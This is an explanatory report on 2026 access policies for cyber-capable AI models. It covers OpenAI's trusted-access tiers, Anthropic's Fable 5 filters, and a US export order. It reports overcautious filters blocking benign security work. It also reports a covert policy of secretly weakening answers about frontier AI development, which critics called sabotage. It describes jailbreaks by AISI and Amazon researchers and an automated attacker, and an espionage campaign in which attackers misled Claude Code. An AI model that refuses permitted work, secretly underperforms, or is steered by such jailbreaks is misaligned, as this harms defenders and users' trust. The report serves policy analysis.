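AISI's experts then tested the safeguards and in six hours developed a universal jailbreak, a method that got the model to help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured one. OpenAI said that its final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified, but this did not show whether AISI's method still worked.

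The jailbreak exposed a weakness in OpenAI's design. The public GPT-5.5 had nearly the same skills as the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, so an attacker who got past its filters didn't need to pass an identity check. With Mythos Preview, an attacker would need to gain access before even trying a jailbreak. The Decoder suggested that GPT-5.5's public release showed Anthropic could have been less cautious. The equal test scores support that only if OpenAI's safeguards worked, which AISI couldn't confirm. Still, the jailbreak took six hours of expert work, which is a real obstacle for an amateur, and someone who keeps using a jailbreak risks a ban.

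### Stricter rules for stronger models

In August OpenAI divided trusted access into Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with fewer refusals, and Daybreak Red, which adds the specialised cyber models. It had just delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after tests showed that the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

A specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. It also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of customers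 because of the harm it could do if misused.

OpenAI's rules at the end of November were as follows:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard filters | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard filters | Standard filters, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
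| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard filters | Standard filters | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

In August, OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply, though a few had access as exceptions. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still face the same filters as the general public on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best general model.

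### Verification and invitation compared

OpenAI admitted many more defenders than Anthropic. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, while Anthropic's Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Researchers and small companies that Anthropic would not have thought to invite could apply to OpenAI. Anthropic's method had the advantage of starting with the makers of the most widely used software.

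The two methods have since become more alike. Anthropic began taking applications from security teams in October. OpenAI had promised clear, objective criteria in April, but under its current rules it also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Anthropic made a similar judgment when it chose partners, and a large security vendor will meet this standard more easily than a two-person consultancy.

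Adult students can apply for Blue, but they can't get Red unless they belong to an approved organisation. Small firms can apply for both, although paying for OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval. To build Daybreak access into services for customers, they need a separate partner programme, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes as a way for vetted security companies to use GPT-5.5 on their customers' behalf. The rules contain no general ban on foreigners, but OpenAI's subsidies for poorer defenders began in the United States.

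People who fail to get access may use other models instead. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. It isn't clear how many have done so. A researcher who runs an open model privately loses little if it is good enough for the job, but OpenAI loses a customer and cannot monitor the work.

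### Defenders who need more than access

A water utility with one IT employee may pass every check and still have nobody to use the model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats this mainly as a problem of money and expertise. It recommends that Congress fund security work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that technology companies publish some of their defensive tools as open source, and that a non-profit organisation share expertise and steady funding among open-source projects.

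Under the CSIS plan, the government would decide which vulnerabilities are most urgent, share patches that many organisations could use, and provide experts for old or unusual systems. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and Google would benefit from wider use of AI in defence. But Glasswing's results showed that the shortage of people to fix flaws is real.

OpenAI offered part of this help itself. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for utilities, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and similar groups. It also started a pilot with an organisation that helps state and local governments defend their networks.

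OpenAI's $1 billion for Daybreak is credit for its own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Credits can help a water utility find flaws and draft fixes, but the utility also needs someone to install those fixes without interrupting the water supply. If it comes to depend on the models, it will need other funding when the credits run out.

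### Do attackers use models that someone is watching?

The argument for wide access depends partly on what attackers do. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe expects them to gain less from AI. Saxe also thinks they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because developers would catch and block them.

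Anthropic's November 2025 report on an AI-run espionage campaign is a counterexample to that last point. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had told the model they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

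So at least one capable group thought a closed model was worth the risk of exposure. But the case also supports Saxe's argument for monitoring, because Anthropic could see the attack only while the group was using its servers. Anthropic still detected the attack too late to protect the organisations the group had already breached.

OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses was more reassuring. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including propaganda and scam operations as well as hackers. It found that these networks mostly used AI to speed up old methods, and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities. The report predates GPT-5.5, so it is weak evidence of what attackers could gain from the models of 2026.

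These reports show that attackers use closed models and that developers catch some of them, but they can't show how many attackers go unnoticed or have moved to open models. A list of banned accounts doesn't show how much harm the bans prevented, since a banned user may open another account or switch to another company's model.

### Can attackers fake an identity?

Security hawks object that a determined adversary can evade the checks for verified access. It could use a stolen identity, set up a real security company as a front, bribe an employee of an approved firm or take over the employee's computer. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

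Invitation-only access has the same problem. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. OpenAI's scheme has far more members, so there are more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe. But verification makes each attempt take more effort. A criminal gang that spends months building a convincing company can lose its access the first time OpenAI notices an attack, and may leave evidence for the police. An intelligence service has the resources to try again, and the 2025 campaign suggests that even state-backed hackers want the extra labour AI provides.

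Whether wide access protects people better therefore depends on which skills it includes. Good evidence supports giving many people tools that find and fix flaws. By mid-April, OpenAI's code-checking product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, and much of that kind of work doesn't require a model that will attack live systems.

The case for making exploit-writing equally available is weaker, because that work helps attackers more than defenders and AISI's jailbreak showed how much could depend on imperfect filters. OpenAI's outside advisers recommended keeping many kinds of vulnerability research open to everyone, provided that people worked on their own systems, open-source code or test environments and the model produced only defensive results, such as tests and fixes. They thought some more advanced work should remain limited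 to verified defenders.

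## Filters on Fable 5 and their cost to defenders

On June 9, 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale, had classifiers that redirected risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber filters, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. For either version, customers paid $10 for every million tokens they sent and $50 for every million the model produced, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

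OpenAI was already removing some filters for individuals who verified their identity. Anthropic planned to take applications for Mythos 5 but had not started, so a security worker outside Glasswing could either use Fable 5 with all its filters or stay with an older model.

### What happens to a request

When a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a payment system, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. The probe checks all traffic this way and flags anything that seems to concern cybersecurity. Flagged exchanges go to a second language model, trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes these two stages, and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the same design for Fable 5.

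Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, on versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. A company that connects its software to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) gets a refusal that identifies the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The company pays nothing if the refusal comes before any output, but the job fails unless the company has set up an automatic retry on another model.

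Other classifiers covered biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic also began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The retention creates the same difficulty for security firms as OpenAI's limits on private use. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model without retention while it built a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

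### Where Anthropic drew the line

In July, after a government order had taken Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort security work.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Blocked all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Blocked it until Anthropic could better identify legitimate users |
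| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Blocked a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allowed it, with some mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the first category because it helps attackers far more than defenders, though the company concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. The second category is everyday work for security professionals. Whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

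Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that it considered probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests harder to disguise, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The company knew that this would frustrate people but accepted it so that it could release the model's other abilities quickly.

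### The complaints

The filters frustrated some security professionals. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filter. Anthropic classifies secure coding as benign, so the filter was failing by the company's own standard.

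Anthropic said at launch that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers everyone who uses the model, most of whom never ask about security. CovertSwarm, a penetration-testing firm, wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job".

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi defended the filters by arguing that without ones this strict, Anthropic would have released nothing, and everyone would have used Opus 4.8 all the time, not Mythos. This is a good reply to the claim that the filters made defenders worse off than before, since Opus 4.8 was still available on the old terms. It is less persuasive as a defence of blocking "write secure code", because a more accurate filter could have allowed that without helping attackers.

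Critics also objected to limits that users could not see. Anthropic disclosed deep in the model's 319-page system card that it would secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about developing frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. It would not notify users or switch them to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

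Anthropic apologised within a day, on June 10, and made these limits visible too. It kept the limits, partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by former Defense Department strategist Matthew Ferren, dates the apology to June 11 and describes the targets as users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology. But the filter against distillation, the usual way of copying a model, had been visible from the start.

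The hidden limits did not apply to security work, but they gave defenders a reason to worry. A programmer can use another tool if a model refuses to check a program for flaws, but may release a flawed program if the model secretly does a poor job and reports that it found nothing. Ferren also warned that allies would not adopt American models whose developers could weaken them without notice.

Even the visible switches between models were easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them in a separate log, and professional testers had to search it to find out which model had done the work, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

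### How often the filters blocked the wrong requests

Independent testers found very different block rates because they asked different questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of these blocks were intentional, because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at launch.

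In a small test in June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but the filters on Fable 5 blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 15 on computer security.

The result for computer security seems to contradict both Vals AI and the complaints. The most likely explanation is that the cyber classifier reacts to practical work, such as examining code, and not to textbook knowledge. The sample was also only 15 questions, so a filter that wrongly blocks one security question in six could plausibly have blocked none of them.

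Anthropic changed the filters several times after that, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. At the end of June it added a classifier to stop the jailbreak that had led to the export order. The company admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks.

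Defenders had to wait until September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filters than with Fable 5. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how much better the filters had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

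In a separate test, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. They still blocked more than the filters on two less capable models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking.

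### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly honest people

Any filter of this kind has a base-rate problem. When malicious requests are rare, a filter that wrongly flags even a small share of legitimate requests will flag far more of them than malicious ones. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are malicious. The table shows the results if the filter wrongly blocks a different share of legitimate requests but still stops 950 malicious ones.

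| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Number | Wrongly blocked for each malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 105 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 53 |
| 2% | 19,980 | 21 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 |

If the filters wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, a 60% reduction, about 30,000 more would get through, but legitimate requests would still make up more than 95% of those blocked.

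The wider a filter's safety margin, the more legitimate requests it blocks for each additional malicious one it stops. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are malicious, and the developer raises the catch rate from 95% to 99%, which raises wrongful blocks from 5% to 10%. For every million requests, the filter then stops 40 more malicious ones and blocks 49,950 more legitimate ones, or about 1,250 for each malicious one. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 40 would have led to an attack that shut down a hospital, but it would be hard to justify if all 40 came from people who could get the same answer from another model.

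Sorting requests by type helps, because some types contain a higher proportion of malicious requests than others. If 100,000 of the million were malicious, as might be true of requests to write malware, the original filter would stop 95,000 of them and wrongly block 45,000 harmless ones. This is a good reason for Anthropic to be strict about malware and lenient about debugging.

The count of blocked requests also leaves out what happens after a block. A legitimate user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference between that answer and the one Fable 5 would have given. A malicious user can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. But a real attack takes many successful requests, and a long series of blocked ones gives Anthropic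 a reason to investigate the account.

### How well the filters held

Fable 5's filters blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's tests when testers made no attempt to evade them. In a public bounty programme before the launch, outsiders tried to evade the filters about 100,000 times over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

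Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could go back and try again whenever the filters blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic ones.

Outside specialists got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took five days to get a model behind an earlier version of the filters to exploit a flaw in Firefox. AISI tested the final version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, AISI could get the model to take some harmful actions in sequence, but not to complete a long attack.

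AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, but it warned against comparisons with Fable 5, because it had little time with that model and had to adapt its methods. Its Fable 5 results still suggest that the bounty programmes made the filters look stronger against experts than they were. CAISI, which tested the filters before and after the June change, agreed with Anthropic that they were extraordinarily strong. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that filters were "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the model still has the hacking ability and patient attackers will keep looking for a way to reach it.

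After outside organisations ran further tests on Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest grade on a scale that Anthropic had introduced over the summer, so the statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks one grade lower.

### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic drew up the scale because developers and governments had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Getting a model to explain a well-known bug and getting it to carry out attacks on demand could both be reported as a jailbreak. Anthropic developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it as an early draft.

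The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
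- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise that level, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

The first question applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored as serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

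This is a sensible way to avoid panic over trivial jailbreaks. But as other developers release models that can do the same things, a jailbreak of Fable gets a lower severity score even though it is just as useful to a criminal. The score measures what fixing the jailbreak would achieve, not how much danger people are in. Scoring also requires judgment, and a developer that scores its own failures has an interest in low scores. A shared standard would let CAISI or a rival developer check its scores.

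Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, where outside researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

### Can a filter separate attack from defence?

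Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that such filters rely on a distinction between attack and defense that barely exists. Williamson quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who said that "the first steps of either exploiting or defending a network look exactly the same". Williamson also argues that determined attackers will eventually get capable models and ignore the rules, so restrictions at best delay them and at worst leave defenders with weaker tools than the attackers have.

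This was a strong objection to the June filters, which blocked much of the searching for flaws that both attackers and defenders start with. It is weaker against the September filters, which let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but still send exploit writing and penetration testing to the Opus models. Anthropic now allows much of the shared first step and blocks later ones, where the interests of attackers and defenders diverge more.

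Anthropic's test results support letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws but not write exploits. In one test, models searched open-source programs for flaws and tried to exploit what they found. Mythos 5.1, which has no cyber filters in such tests, found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4. Letting Fable 5.1 search for flaws therefore seems to give attackers little that they could not get from Opus 5, while letting it write exploits would give them much more. The test covered only one class of flaw, in programs with known crashes, so Mythos 5.1 may still be better than Opus 5 at finding subtler flaws.

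Anthropic also blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user doesn't have. Attackers are more likely to lack the source code than the companies that wrote the software. But a hospital with an old scanner that the manufacturer no longer fixes also lacks the code, and it can't use Fable 5.1 to help find out how exposed it is.

Some defenders can get around this problem with Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest fixes for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, which gives them some of the strongest model's skill without letting them ask it for an attack.

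Penetration testers need working attacks. In September, Anthropic recommended that they apply to its Cyber Verification Program and use Opus 5 with fewer filters, since the programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 was less reliable when Anthropic tested how well the models could turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. It succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245.

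## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model.

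### The executive order of June 2

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order promising a much gentler approach. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests behind that decision are classified. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing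 or approval of new models.

Other parts of the order addressed two defensive needs that Project Glasswing had shown. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

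### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

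On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, reports that the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cyber filters, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than the filters.

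Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

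Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It would give government testers early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, warn officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

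### Why the legal instrument was new

The June 12 order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

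The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that could reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Export law covers more than shipments abroad. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an engineer in California gives a Chinese colleague the plans for a restricted machine, the law treats that as an export to China.

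But answering a prompt probably does not release any technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

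The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue from distillation, meaning that if a rival can copy a model by questioning it, selling access could give away some of the technology. But the rules exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export provision, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. If that possibility doesn't make a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

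The order's scope was also new. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The withdrawal restored Legion's access to Fable but did not settle whether the government can issue such an order again.

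### The government's case

Only safeguards stop a Fable customer from using the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote at the launch that models of this class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". If someone found a broadly effective way around the safeguards, Anthropic would in effect be selling Mythos 5 to anyone with a credit card, including Chinese and Russian intelligence officers.

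Within days of the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), a briefing by the risk-analysis firm RANE, says the Amazon report raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. Amazon was a credible source because it had a strong financial reason not to raise a false alarm. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026).

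Officials could not know at first how widely the method would work. AISI's testers had widened a narrow jailbreak of their own within about two days, so this one could plausibly be widened too. The government could lift an unnecessary order after a few weeks, whereas an intelligence service that used the model to enter a power company's network might stay there for years. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, an mtslive newsletter that mostly mocks the episode, gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because officials had time-sensitive information from a trusted company and reversed their decision in under three weeks.

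The order was still poorly suited to the danger. Foreign intelligence services already have skilled hackers, so they gain less from the model than an amateur would, as mtslive also argues. The nationality rule cut off a Canadian hospital but would not stop a spy who used an American's account. Spies were kept out only by the total shutdown, which the letter did not require.

Politics may have played a part in the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export order, according to a Fox Business headline. However, two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which is some evidence that officials were worried about the models and not only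 about Anthropic.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its June 12 statement, the company said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood the method to be asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic warned that if every developer had to recall models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

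By the end of the month, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Its new account added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model on sale since October 2025.

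This is the comparison needed to assess marginal risk, and it is strong evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what the same technique could have got from Fable 5 on a problem too hard for Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only into the filters' safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though CAISI also thought highly of the filters.

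If Anthropic's account is right, the technical result of the order was a filter against something that a cheap older model would do anyway. The filter also gave defenders more false alarms during ordinary coding.

### The experts' open letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. The letter had 126 signatures at the time of SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. At least 26 signatories were current or former heads of security and 21 were chief executives. The signatories included the head of the security company Sophos and a former chief responsible-AI officer of the NSA.

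They argued that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which programmers need and nobody should treat as an attack. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. They also guessed that the Chinese government probably had better models in private.

They asked for future rules to be based on scientific evidence and made through a democratic process, with advice from industry and universities. They wanted restrictions to go no further than public safety requires. They also wanted enforcement to be transparent and to give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic had received no written explanation and no time to fix problems.

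Like Schneier's earlier complaint, the claim that Mythos is not unique holds up better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites tests by the security start-up Aisle in which all eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search a whole operating system for the flaw. And in Xiao and colleagues' Windows tests, only Mythos Preview could take full control of the machine.

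Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some of the letter's signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself, and that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos even if the government gave in.

Korman's second point is relevant to how much harm the order did. Because Fable 5 had filters, most security teams lost a good programming assistant, not a powerful security tool. The defenders with the most to lose were the roughly 200 members of Glasswing, who could use Mythos 5, but they presumably kept Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models.

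### Were attackers waiting for Fable?

Joshua Saxe, the security researcher who favours wide access with monitoring, made a more general case against the order in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Saxe argued that defenders were already losing before AI arrived. When Saxe's employers tested their defences, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. Saxe concluded that a new model can't do much for attackers who already get in when they choose, but could give every security engineer a hundred tireless assistants.

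The premise is believable, though it rests mainly on experience. A penetration test shows what happens when a skilled team attacks one target, but not how many targets such teams have time for. Many badly defended organisations are safe on a given day only because nobody competent is attacking them. Cheap AI labour could expose them to competent attacks even if no single network became easier to enter.

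Saxe also argues that attackers aren't short of zero-days, because if they were, AI tools should already have caused a flood of breaches. Even stealthy breaches on that scale would have left more traces than anyone had seen by June. This is reasonable evidence about the models attackers could get at the time, but weak evidence about Mythos 5, because Anthropic had kept that class of model from the public. An attacker with such a model may not need zero-days, because the model can also turn published fixes into exploits.

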